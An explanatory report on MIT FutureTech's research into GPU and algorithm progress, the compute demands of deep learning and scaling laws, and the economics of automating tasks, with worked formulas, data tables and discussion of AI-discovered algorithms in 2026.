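# MIT FutureTech's research on computing trends, algorithmic progress and the economics of automation

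## What is MIT FutureTech, and what does a reader need to know first?

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies how fast computing and artificial intelligence (AI) improve, and how that improvement affects the economy. It is part of both the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre within MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. Its director, Neil Thompson, holds master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics and a doctorate in business and public policy. Thompson told Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that the group had more than 100 people, about half of them computer scientists and half economists.

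The group grew out of Thompson's work on Moore's law and set out to learn how progress in computing turns into economic growth, according to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*. Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. That doubling drove computing forward for decades, but chip makers are now approaching the physical and economic limits on shrinking transistors. The group officially launched with a $13 million grant in 2022, although Thompson's official biography, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, gives 2019 as the founding year.

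A much smaller grant through the foundation Good Ventures had already paid for an early version of the programme in 2020, which studied how better algorithms affect growth, how much computing power machine-learning methods use to reach their performance, and what a deep-learning project costs. Thompson has raised more than $25 million in all. About $20 million came in four grants from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the rest came from backers that include the National Science Foundation, IBM and Accenture.

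Two partners, Epoch AI and IBM, appear repeatedly in FutureTech's studies. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of AI. When it started, Epoch listed CSAIL among its close collaborators and Thompson among its advisers. Researchers from Epoch and FutureTech later wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known estimates of progress in training methods. An Epoch figure that agrees with a FutureTech figure is therefore not always independent support for it. IBM both funds FutureTech and collaborates on its research. Brian Goehring of IBM's Institute for Business Value co-wrote *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) with four others. It is the group's main study of automation costs and covers computer vision.

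The group also researches quantum computing and runs the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists. The group's work on computing trends and automation uses a small set of terms, half from computer science and half from economics.

### Counting computation

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the formula gives good answers. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it.

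All this comes down to arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two abbreviations are easy to confuse.) The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that its training used. For language models Ho and colleagues use a standard approximation:

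C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

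Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. The parameters no longer need adjusting, so only the first two operations per parameter remain, and the same model uses about 2 billion FLOP per token. After 60 billion tokens, three times the amount of text in its training, inference has used as much computation as training did. That is 600 tokens for each of a hundred million users. The developer pays for training compute once, but the total cost of inference grows with every use.

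Converting FLOP into dollars requires the price of computing. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The training run above would take 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, on that chip and cost about $167. A chip twice as fast at the same rent would halve the cost, as would a training method that needed half as many operations.

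### Loss and scaling laws

The value of cheaper computing depends on how good the resulting model is. Language models are usually judged by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text. An average of 2.30 means that the model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

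A language model with lower loss is generally more capable, but an employer cannot tell from the loss whether the model can draft a contract. Loss is still a useful measure because it changes smoothly, and because researchers have recorded it for many years on the same collections of text, which lets them compare old models with new ones.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources a developer puts in. The simplest kind is a power law. As an illustration (the numbers are made up for easy arithmetic), let

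L = 4 × C^(−0.1)

where L is the loss and C is training compute, in multiples of some starting amount. At the starting amount the loss is 4.0. Ten times as much compute brings it to about 3.2, a hundred times to 2.5 and a thousand times to 2.0. Every tenfold increase takes the same proportion off the loss, about 21%, and so a smaller absolute amount than the tenfold increase before it. Halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the law is a straight line, which is why researchers are tempted to extend it beyond their data.

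Small differences in the fitted exponent, here 0.1, produce very large differences in the projected cost of a better model. If the exponent were 0.2, halving the loss would take only 32 times the compute.

Ho and colleagues start from a fuller version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the error from limited model size, and the third is the error from limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. If N grows while D stays fixed, the second term shrinks towards zero but the third does not change, so a developer does better to raise both. If N and D each grow with the square root of compute, and α and β are equal, both error terms shrink as C^(−α/2), and the loss above E again follows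 the simple power law. An α of 0.2 would give the exponent of 0.1 in the illustration.

### Effective compute

Scaling laws assume a fixed training method, but methods improve. Ho and colleagues measure that improvement by the compute it saves, so one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. They can therefore compare very different inventions, such as a new network design and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, in the same unit.

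Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference date. If a developer doubles physical compute and adopts methods that need only a fifth as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises tenfold. Under the illustrative law, this lowers the loss from 4.0 to 3.2, as ten times the physical compute would have done with the old methods.

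The multiplication, though, assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of any size. If a method saves half the compute in a small experiment but 90% in a very large run, no single factor describes the saving, and an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the runs being compared.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A baker mixes dough, shapes loaves, minds the oven and checks ingredients for spoilage. A camera with suitable software might do the checking but none of the other tasks. Economists therefore ask whether AI can do each task, then add up the answers, rather than asking whether it can "do a baker's job" as a whole.

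For the United States, the list of tasks comes from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work they involve. A researcher can combine O*NET with wage data and an estimate of how workers divide their time to put a value on a task. If a worker earns $50,000 a year and spends 5% of their working time checking ingredients, the employer spends about $2,500 a year on that task, which is the most it could save in that worker's wages by automating it.

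Much of the earlier research measured only exposure, meaning whether AI could technically perform a task. Svanberg and colleagues object that exposure cannot predict the pace of automation because it leaves out whether automating a task would be worth the cost. In their commentary *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), Thompson and Damian Saccocio recall that in computer vision, only 23% of the wages paid for exposed tasks were for work worth automating at the costs of the time.

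The bundle is a simplification, because tasks in a real job depend on one another. The baker who checks the flour may notice other things on the way to the storeroom, and a person who does half of a job may not cost half as much to employ. Freeing 5% of a baker's time does not let the employer dismiss the baker, so the $2,500 saving is real only if the baker does something useful with that time, or if there are enough bakers for the freed hours to add up to a whole post.

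### From the cost of computing to work

Cost links the group's technical studies to its economic ones. Better chips lower the price of a FLOP, and better algorithms lower the number of FLOP needed for a given level of performance. If the price of a FLOP halves while algorithms cut the number needed to a third, the same performance costs a sixth of what it did. The models' need for computing power puts pressure on these costs. Thompson and co-authors argued in a 2020 study, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, that progress in the field relied heavily on growing amounts of computing power.

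Firms then compare the cost of an AI system with the cost of the people who do the task now. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, Fleming, Li and Thompson summarise a framework in which this comparison depends on what the labour costs, how proficient the system must be at the task, and whether adopting it makes economic sense for the firm. The required proficiency matters because a system that is right 99% of the time can cost far more to build than one that is right 90% of the time, and some tasks tolerate errors much better than others.

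The system has a fixed cost and a marginal cost. The fixed cost is what a firm pays to build it, including any fine-tuning, which is further training that fits an existing model to a particular job. The marginal cost is what one more unit of work costs once the system is running. Danial Lashkari, an economist affiliated with the group, stresses in MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment* that AI has a substantial training cost that does not rise with the scale of production. A large firm can spread that cost over many more hours of work than a small one, so two firms with the same technology and prices may sensibly make opposite choices about automation.

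Those choices affect workers one task at a time. Automating a task removes some paid hours from an occupation. Thompson argues that wages then rise if the remaining work requires more expertise than before, and fall if it requires less.

How much cheaper computing affects automation depends largely on computing's share of a firm's costs. The firm also has to pay engineers to fit the system into the business and people to review its output and correct mistakes, which Thompson counts as part of the full cost per task. If computing makes up a fifth of the total, halving its price lowers the total by only a tenth, and even free computing would leave four fifths of the cost. Computing can therefore get cheaper quickly while what firms automate changes slowly, unless better models also reduce the need for customisation and checking. A scaling law that accurately predicts a model's loss also does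 not by itself predict how often an employer could use the model's work without correction, so researchers have to measure that by testing models on the tasks themselves.

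## How fast do chips and conventional algorithms improve?

Moore's law depended on shrinking transistors, and until about 2005 smaller transistors also switched faster. When that benefit ran out, progress slowed sharply in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers. Their annual improvement fell from about 48% at the height of Moore's law to about 8% between 2008 and 2013. Over ten years, the earlier rate compounds to a 50-fold improvement and the later rate to a twofold one.

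Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, argued that further speed would have to come from better software, better algorithms and more streamlined hardware. Software leaves a lot of room for improvement because programmers had long preferred code that was quick to write and relied on faster chips to make up for its slowness. One of the paper's examples, as Mytton recounts in *Paper notes*, is a four-line matrix calculation in Python. It ran 47 times as fast when rewritten in C, and 62,806 times as fast as the Python version once programmers had tuned it to the chip. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* describes how such waste builds up as programmers adapt old code to new purposes. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as custom code, twenty layers of adaptation make the code about 100 times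 less efficient than it could be.

But a firm can remove that waste from a program only once, and the next program may have much less of it. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* therefore warns that these gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

Thompson and a co-author then asked who would still get faster computers. A specialised chip does fewer kinds of calculation than a CPU but does them faster. Designing one has a large fixed cost, and while CPUs improved by 48% a year, a buyer could get much of the same benefit by waiting for a faster CPU. In their model, at that rate of improvement, a chip 100 times as fast as a CPU repaid its design cost only if users needed about 83,000 chips. When CPUs improved by 8% a year, 15,000 were enough. For a chip twice as fast as a CPU, the threshold fell from a million to 81,000.

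They concluded that computing was splitting into a fast lane of applications that move to specialised chips and a slow lane of those that stay on CPUs. Deep learning would move because it performs vast numbers of similar calculations. Databases would stay because they are poorly suited to specialised chips, and so would a scientist's unusual calculation, because the market for a chip to run it is too small. The split also reinforces itself, because each large user who leaves CPUs takes away revenue that would have paid for improving them.

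### Graphics chips

The fast lane runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of similar calculations at once. Engineers designed them for drawing images, but the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, suits them just as well. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 chips that NVIDIA, the dominant maker, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a constant growth rate to each measure:

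| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| Speed, 32-bit arithmetic | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Speed, 64-bit arithmetic | 20.1% to 40.1% | 3.79 to 2.05 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power rating | 4.6% | about 15 years |

The number of bits determines how precisely the chip stores each number. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, whereas many scientific simulations need 64. The two lanes therefore exist within a single product line. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, as the company used the space on the chip for AI instead.

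Memory matters because a processor can only calculate with numbers it has received. Bandwidth is the rate at which data travel between the memory and the processor, and 16-bit speed has outgrown it by 32.5% a year, or a factor of about 17 over a decade. To keep a new chip busy, a program therefore has to do about 17 times as much arithmetic on each number it fetches as it did ten years earlier. Otherwise the processor spends time waiting for data, a problem that engineers call the memory wall.

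Buyers care about FLOP per dollar, which improved by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate it doubles about every two years, compared with every 1.43 years for performance before accounting for price. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, so it takes about nine years to double. The price data are the weakest part of the study. NVIDIA seldom publishes official prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of these calculations.

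Their speeds are also theoretical maxima, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. Part of the growth came from changes that NVIDIA cannot repeat. In 2016 and 2017 it added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and then "Tensor Cores", units that multiply small tables of numbers in one go, and these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years is about 14% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise a similar objection to "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive. Its thousandfold gain in eight years comes partly from comparing 16-bit speed on old chips with 4-bit speed on new ones.

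Epoch AI's estimate for 16-bit speed is much lower, at 36% a year. It covers about 170 devices from many makers and treats Tensor Cores as a separate category, while Del Sozzo and colleagues follow the chips that AI firms mostly buy. But the two estimates for 32-bit arithmetic per dollar are almost the same, at 30% and 31% a year. A third estimate, by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, is that the cost of computing falls by about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% gain in computing per dollar. So the estimates differ mainly on how quickly the best chips get faster, and buyers have paid for much of that extra speed in higher prices.

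Access to the best chips also depends on policy. Under the American export rules of January 2025, the fastest chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the fastest chip NVIDIA could sell to restricted countries such as China. The gap shrank to 3.54 times in December 2025, when the government allowed sales of the H200, a better chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that either gap would last, because export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading.

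### Measuring progress in algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure for solving a well-defined problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's speed by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs four times as many when n doubles. These formulas leave out constant multipliers, so 0.5n² and 3n² both count as n².

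Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used such formulas to compare algorithms with hardware. Earlier claims that algorithms had outpaced chips relied on a few favourable examples. Sherry and Thompson instead took every problem that the authors of 57 textbooks had considered important and traced its history through more than 1,137 research papers. That gave them 113 "families", each a problem together with the exact algorithms that solve it. They then calculated:

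improvement = steps of the old algorithm at size n ÷ steps of the new algorithm at size n

yearly rate = improvement^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. Suppose that a new algorithm replaces n² steps with n log n, using logarithms to base 2. At n = 1,000 the old algorithm takes a million steps and the new one about 10,000, an improvement of 100 times. At n = 1,000,000 the figures are a trillion and about 20 million, an improvement of 50,000 times. If t is 20 years, the yearly rate is 26% for the small input and 72% for the large one. Sherry and Thompson's hardware baseline, the speed of CPUs on a standard test from 1978 to 2017, grew faster than the first rate and more slowly than the second. The same discovery therefore loses to Moore's law on a thousand items and beats it on a million.

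In their results, the share of families that improved faster than hardware rose with problem size, from 18% at n = 1,000 to 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. At those sizes, the median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year. It overtook hardware only at about a trillion items.

The distribution around the median is very lopsided. Nearly half the families had barely improved, while 14% had gained more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew as a power of n. Progress also comes in jumps. The algorithms in one family find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first, in 1977, took n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had cut this to n², then n log n, then n, with no further reduction since.

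Dropping the constants could make newer algorithms look better than they are, but Sherry and Thompson found almost the same improvement with the constants as without in the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps. Matrix multiplication is an important exception, because neural networks run on matrices, which are tables of numbers. The matrix multiplication algorithms with the best formulas have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson could tell, nobody has ever used them.

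The choice of baseline matters more. Most of the hardware record dates from before CPUs slowed down, and a median algorithm family gaining 15% a year would easily beat a CPU gaining 8%. But the algorithms' averages also include decades when improvements were more common. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a thesis that Thompson supervised, found that a third of the known families improved in the 1970s and only 7% in the 2010s.

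Mytton questions how many textbook algorithms appear in the programs that most people write. The study also covers only problems with a provably correct answer, which excludes recognising a face or predicting the next word, so its rates don't measure algorithmic progress in language models.

Liu asked whether progress had slowed because researchers had already found the fastest possible algorithms. A lower bound is the proven minimum number of steps that any algorithm needs to solve a problem. For example, sorting a list of n items by comparing them takes at least log(n!) comparisons, because the items can be in n! different orders and each yes-or-no comparison at best halves the possibilities. This minimum grows as n log n, and mergesort, a well-known method, already matches that growth. Liu found that 64% of the 113 families had reached their lower bound and another 15% were close, and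 suggested that the slowdown might be "a triumph in disguise".

### Memory and approximation

Algorithms can also improve by using less memory, which would help with the memory wall. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, worked out the memory use of more than 800 algorithms in 118 families. They derived most of the figures themselves because only 14% of the original papers gave one. About 80% of families had seen no improvement since their first algorithm. In the other 20%, the memory needed for a billion items fell faster than access to ordinary memory chips sped up, though access speed has improved by only about 3% a year since 2000.

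Memory use often had little room to improve, because in 84% of families the best algorithm's working memory grows no faster than the input. Where it grows as n², an input of just 64,000 items fills a typical computer's entire 32 gigabytes of memory. In 17% of families, programmers now have to choose between the fastest algorithm and the one that uses the least memory, and that share has been rising. Since running times have improved much more than memory use, Rome and colleagues suspect that progress in algorithms has contributed to the memory wall.

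Another way to avoid a slow algorithm is to accept an approximate answer. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour of a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took the equivalent of 136 years on one processor. An approximate algorithm can find a tour of 100,000 stops in minutes, and that tour is guaranteed to be at most one and a half times the shortest possible length.

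Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined the same 118 problems and found that approximation had substantially improved the running time of only about a fifth. Where it works, the gains can be very large. At least a quarter of the problems with no known practical exact algorithm became tractable with approximation. It also raised the share of problems solvable in time proportional to the size of the input, which very large datasets require, from 35% to 43%.

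Li and colleagues caution that the same limit may apply to AI. Neural networks also approximate, so if few classical problems have approximate algorithms with guarantees, many functions that networks learn will probably lack guarantees too. This is a reasonable concern about reliability, but it matters less for usefulness, because a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible input and a network may do well on the inputs people actually give it.

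### Algorithms found by AI in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer than n log n steps to multiply whole numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, OpenAI established that the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform grows as n times the square root of log n in the standard model for counting them.

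Under Sherry and Thompson's formula, going from n log n to n√(log n) makes an algorithm faster by a factor of √(log n), which is about 3.2 for a thousand items, 4.5 for a million and 5.5 for a billion. GPUs take about three years to achieve the same 4.5-fold gain in 16-bit speed as the algorithm does for a million items. The formula ignores constants, so the new algorithm will be slower on a million items if its constant is more than 4.5 times the old one's.

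A second result from October bears directly on the group's earlier findings. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which also disproves a strong version of the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. *Superlinear Lower Bounds Based on ETH* (2020) defines the hypothesis as the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination of v variables takes 2^v attempts. The strong version covers longer conditions and implies that, as they lengthen, no algorithm does appreciably better than trying every combination. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model had found without human input.

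At least one of Liu's lower bounds assumed the strong version. Biologists compare DNA by sequence alignment, which counts the single-letter changes that turn one string into another. An algorithm taking n² steps has existed since 1968, and in 2015 two teams proved that nothing substantially faster was possible if the strong hypothesis was true. Liu noted this condition and said that most computer scientists believed the hypothesis. Liu counted the problem as finished, but it now belongs among the open problems.

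Moving one of the 113 families only lowers Liu's 64% to 63%. But the same assumption is widely used. *Computations with polynomial evaluation oracle* (2023) lists bounds that depend on it for problems about graphs, sets and logic, and any family in Liu's count with such a bound has to move too. The bound for sorting still holds, because its proof needs no unproved assumption. Li and colleagues' statements about which problems are intractable if P and NP differ also still hold, because whether P and NP differ is a separate question that remains open.

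The refutation removes a reason to think faster sequence alignment is impossible, but it does not provide a faster method. Even for 3-SAT, the practical effect may be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of steps fell from 2^v to 2^(v/log v). With 1,000 variables, that would still be about 10^30 steps, which would take more than 30,000 years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second. Sherry and Thompson score an advance from one impossibly long running time to another as zero.

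The 2026 results weaken the explanation that progress slowed because most of the work was done. David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note on the new algorithm that specialists had widely believed n log n to be the best possible running time for multiplication. Specialists had also trusted the hypothesis behind the alignment bound. If AI systems keep overturning such beliefs, the 7% of algorithm families that improved in the 2010s will be a poor guide to the coming decade.

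## Why does deep learning need so much computing power?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Computer scientists can prove how many steps sorting a list takes, but they have no similar proof of how much training a neural network needs to reach a given accuracy. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues therefore estimated this from other researchers' published results. They found that modest gains in accuracy had come with enormous increases in computing power, and concluded that progress along the same lines would soon become unaffordable. They also offered a theoretical explanation, which starts with how much data a model needs.

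### Where the fourth power comes from

When a model learns from n examples, its typical error generally shrinks no faster than 1/√n, just as a poll's margin of error shrinks with the number of people interviewed. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, improving it by a factor of k therefore requires at least k² times as much data.

Neural networks also need more computing power because of their size. Noisy Student, the best image-recognition system in 2020, had 480 million parameters but trained on only 1.2 million labelled images. It was overparameterised, meaning it had more parameters than training examples. With older statistical methods, a model like that would fit random quirks in its training data and do badly on new data. The usual training method for neural networks, which starts from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps, largely avoids this problem.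 But to stay overparameterised, a network has to grow along with its data, so k² times as much data requires k² times as many parameters.

Training compute grows with the product of the two:

compute ∝ parameters × data ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error takes four times the data and four times the parameters, so it takes 16 times the compute. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times the compute. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted would give the same fourth-power relationship between error reduction and compute if both its exponents were 0.5.

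Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and treat the fourth power as a minimum. The weakest part of the calculation is the step from data to parameters. Noisy Student had 400 parameters for every image, so its developers could have added much more data before it stopped being overparameterised. As long as the network stays the same size, compute grows only as k².

A simulation in the same paper shows why it can be useful for a model to have so many parameters. In the simulation, an outcome depends on 10 of 1,000 possible variables, and a model has to learn how. A model restricted in advance to the right 10 needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that considers all 1,000 needs 1,500. Regularisation, here a penalty for using too many variables, reduces that to 175. It saves much less computation, because the computer still has to work through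 all 1,000 variables. If an expert picks nine of the right variables and one wrong one, the model learns quickly at first but then stops improving, however much data it gets. Deep learning is like the regularised model. It can find patterns that no expert specified, but it needs somewhat more data and much more computation than a model limited to the right variables.

### What the papers showed

The 2020 study drew on 1,058 papers reporting results on five benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that let researchers compare models. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. MS COCO tests object detection, in which the model must also draw a box around each object. The other three test answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), picking out the names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL) and translating English into French (WMT).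 Few papers reported how much computing power their models used, so each regression uses only 13 to 51 models.

The regression is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(error) = a − b × log(compute)

exponent = 1/b

For ImageNet b was 0.11, so compute grew with about the ninth power of performance. The authors also calculated what they call the hardware burden, which is the number of processors times their speed times the training time. In 2022 a revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* extended the search to 1,527 papers and gave new exponents:

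| Benchmark | Exponent, 2020 | Compute to halve the error | Exponent, 2022 | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from operations | 9 | 512 times | 12.1 | 4,400 times |
| ImageNet, from hardware | about 14 | 16,000 times | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| SQuAD | 7.7 | 210 times | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| MS COCO | about 50 | 10^15 times | 16.0 | 66,000 times |
| CoNLL | about 50 | 10^15 times | 37.2 | 1.6 × 10^11 times |
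| WMT | about 50 | 10^15 times | no estimate | |

All of these are far above the 16 times that the fourth power implies. The ninth power became the best-known figure, but it isn't directly comparable with the theory because it is based on the operations a network uses to process one image and leaves out how many images it processed in training. The revision counted operations over all of training and put the ImageNet exponent between 10.6 and 14.1, with 95% confidence.

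The exponents for the other benchmarks are much less certain. Adding two more years of papers lowered the one for object detection from about 50 to 16, and the confidence interval for CoNLL ran from 20 to 200. The SQuAD figures are not quite comparable because the revision scored answers more strictly.

Better chips provided only a small part of the extra compute. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) compares two ImageNet models. NASNet-A, from 2018, made half as many errors as AlexNet, from 2012, but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Hardware improvements accounted for a factor of six. The developers got the rest by using more processors or running them for longer, both of which cost money.

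The same article suggests that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth may leave room for better algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, roughly estimates that a leading ImageNet model could in principle have been trained with about ten billion times fewer FLOP. That estimate depends on guesses about how complicated the images are, so it is at most a reason to think that the measured exponents are not fixed.

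### Compute or better methods?

Later models used more compute than earlier ones but also had better designs, so a line fitted to their results cannot separate the two effects. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a related objection in a July 2020 Alignment Forum discussion, *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Gwern argued that the 2020 paper relied on scattered results from the literature instead of the many controlled experiments in which researchers had already enlarged a single design step by step.

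In the revision, Thompson and colleagues replied that such experiments can be misleading. If the small versions of a design are unusually bad, accuracy rises steeply with size and the design seems to scale well. For the NASNet family, compute grew as performance to the power of only 5.3. Extended to the size of one of the largest vision models, that curve gives an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record, but no NASNet achieved this. EfficientNet, a family close to the best at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 for the whole field on the same measure.

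This is a good reason not to extend the curve of a single design, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. A better test is to add the year of publication to the regression. When the revision does this, the ImageNet exponent rises from 12.1 to 15.5, and halving the error with the methods of a given year takes about 46,000 times the compute. The simpler regression counted some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute, which made extra compute look more effective than it was.

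In the same regression, three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute needed halved about every 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended the ImageNet data and estimated a similar halving time of nine months, though with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They found that better algorithms had contributed about as much to accuracy as more compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had found slower progress, with the compute needed to match AlexNet falling 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. But AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target for newer models, and Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the choice of target can change such estimates about tenfold.

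Developers can therefore reach a lower error by using more computing power or by finding better methods. If the compute required rises with the 15.5th power of the factor by which error falls, going from 9% to 5% on ImageNet with unchanged methods would take about 9,000 times the compute. If methods kept becoming ten times more efficient every three years, they would reduce the compute needed by the same factor in about 12 years. That pace may not continue, and Thompson and colleagues point out that finding better methods may itself take more computing power.

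### The projected costs

The lowest ImageNet error in 2020 was 11.5%, which the study estimated took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to reach. It extended the fitted line to project that an error of 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, and an error of 1% about $10^20. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* repeated the $100 billion figure and added that training a system with 5% error would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Such a system would arrive by 2025 if error rates kept falling as they had.

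Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay this. They expected researchers to find cheaper methods or give up on the problem. They defended the extrapolation as a way to show the size of the challenge, and thought the numbers were so large that they did not need to be precise.

The cost estimates are very imprecise. The 2021 article explains the problem using the ninth power. Going from 11.5% to 5% error is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3^9 is about 1,800, which would turn $1 million into about $2 billion. But the article's published figure of $100 billion matches the hardware exponent of roughly 14, since 2.3^14 is about 116,000. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, and it put the cost of reaching 5% error at $10^19.

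After two years of new data, the revised projection for reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet was 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion, a hundredth of the earlier projected cost. For object detection, the projected cost of reducing the error to 30% fell from $10^15 to $1 million.

### What happened on the benchmarks

By 2022 a model called CoCa had brought the ImageNet error down to 9.0%. Under the 2020 projection, that improvement should have taken about 30 times the compute of the 11.5% model. The revision listed the 9.0% model at 10^23 FLOP and a cost of about $1 million, the same round figures as for 11.5% two years earlier. According to *GATE*, a 2021 model called ViT-Huge/14 reached about 11% with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the study's figure for 11.5%. Some of that difference arises because the study's figure measures hardware burden, which is the computation the processors could have done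 in the time, and processors are never fully busy.

The record barely changed after 2022. In May 2026, CoCa still ranked first among the 22 models listed in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). The list is not exhaustive, but no model on it had reached a 5% error rate by 2025. The warning that progress might stall was therefore right for this benchmark, though cost may not be the main reason, because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

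In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 of the test images, covering 625 of the 1,000 categories. The annotators did not accept the original label for nearly 14% of the images. A model that always agreed with them would be marked wrong on those images, so its error on the original labels could not get near 5%. The best model they tested, EVA-02, scored 90% on the original labels and 96% on the images to which the annotators gave a single label that matched the original.

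Bad labels also distort the measured exponent. The formula in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* has no term for errors that a better model cannot remove, whereas the scaling law for language models includes one, called the irreducible loss. In a made-up example, a model has an error rate of 12%, and half of that comes from bad labels. If a developer uses 16 times as much compute and halves the genuine mistakes, as the fourth power implies, the measured error falls only to 9%. A regression on those two points would give an exponent of 9.6. Some of the gap between the theoretical and measured exponents may therefore come from bad labels in the benchmark.

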